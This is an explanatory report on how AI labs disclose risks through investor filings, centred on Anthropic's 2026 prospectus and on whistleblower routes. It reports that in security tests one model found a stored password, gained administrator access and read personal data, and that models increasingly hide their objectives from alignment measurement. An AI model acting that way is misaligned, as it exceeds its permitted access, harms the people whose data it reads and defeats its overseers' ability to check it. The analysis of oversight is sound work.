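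Listed companies must report every quarter, and must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. A listed lab that lost the weights of an unreleased model might therefore have to tell the public within days, although California would require a report only if the theft hurt someone. The US attorney general can delay the disclosure on national security grounds.

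A company can also mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data on its social network, Google+, but its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court allowed a shareholder lawsuit to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

### Anthropic's prospectus

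Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Anthropic was also direct about internal deployment in its S-1. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company says that models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If those models were misaligned, it wrote, they could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". It added that models are getting better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

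Anthropic said that the unauthorised access during its cybersecurity tests had involved four models, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). One model found a stored password, gained administrator access and read someone's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some of its tests and paused the training environments it considered riskiest.

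Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month to better protect the weights. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) adds that Anthropic warned such measures might slow its progress against competitors. Anthropic did not name the model or say when the delay happened, so outsiders can't be sure whether it was part of the postponement to January that Amodei announced on 30 November, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic had been more forthcoming in August, when it said in its voluntary risk report that staff used the unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding and other work, as Axios reported.

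Mills called the prospectus unusually candid, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. Both are right by different standards. Few companies tell investors that their product might end humanity, but "could" conveys much less than the 10% to 25% probability that Nolan notes Amodei has given.

### Why filings seldom name a capability

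Securities law requires companies to disclose financial risks to investors, which are not the same as the risks to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, therefore proposes a second prospectus covering the public risks.

Companies also have an incentive to keep their warnings general. A broad warning protects a company if shareholders later complain that they weren't told about a risk, while naming a dangerous ability might help competitors and attract regulators. Companies therefore list almost every risk they can think of, and readers can learn little from the length of the list about how likely any one risk is.

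No one tests the models to check what a prospectus says about them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the US stock markets, can question a company about its draft prospectus. But Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus, as every such company must, that no regulator has vouched for the document's accuracy.

An overseer will therefore learn more from the financial parts of investor filings. Companies mention a delayed training run or a suspended test because it might reduce revenue. Their stated hopes are informative too, because investors buy shares based on them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as using AI to improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails. An overseer can learn from this how much the company depends on its internal models.

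Investor filings don't cover every lab. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has no listed shares. Google's and Meta's parent companies are listed, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But a single unreleased model may be too small a part of these companies' business to count as material. Even well-informed investors may be able to do little except sell. At Anthropic, for example, a company that the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

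### Speed, detail and reliability

| Channel | Speed | Detail | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's report to an official | The same day, if the worker is willing | Can name a model, a test and a date | First-hand but partial; the official can check it against the lab's records |
| Public resignation or warning | Unpredictable | Mostly opinion | Sincere if it costs the person something, but hard to check |
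| Prospectus or quarterly report | Months, or days for a material cyberattack | Broad risks, with a few costly events | Lawyers check it and false statements bring lawsuits, but nobody tests the models |

Investor filings can take months to reach the public. Anthropic (2026) gave the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, and the public saw it 21 weeks later. The earliest of the unauthorised intrusions had happened in April, six months before the prospectus became public.

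Employee reports and investor filings are more useful together. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so its staff now have federal protection if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. An employee who knows that the company has described a past failure as only a possibility can report the false statement without showing that the model is dangerous. One federal law protects employees who tell only a manager, but the law that offers double back pay covers only people who have reported to the SEC.
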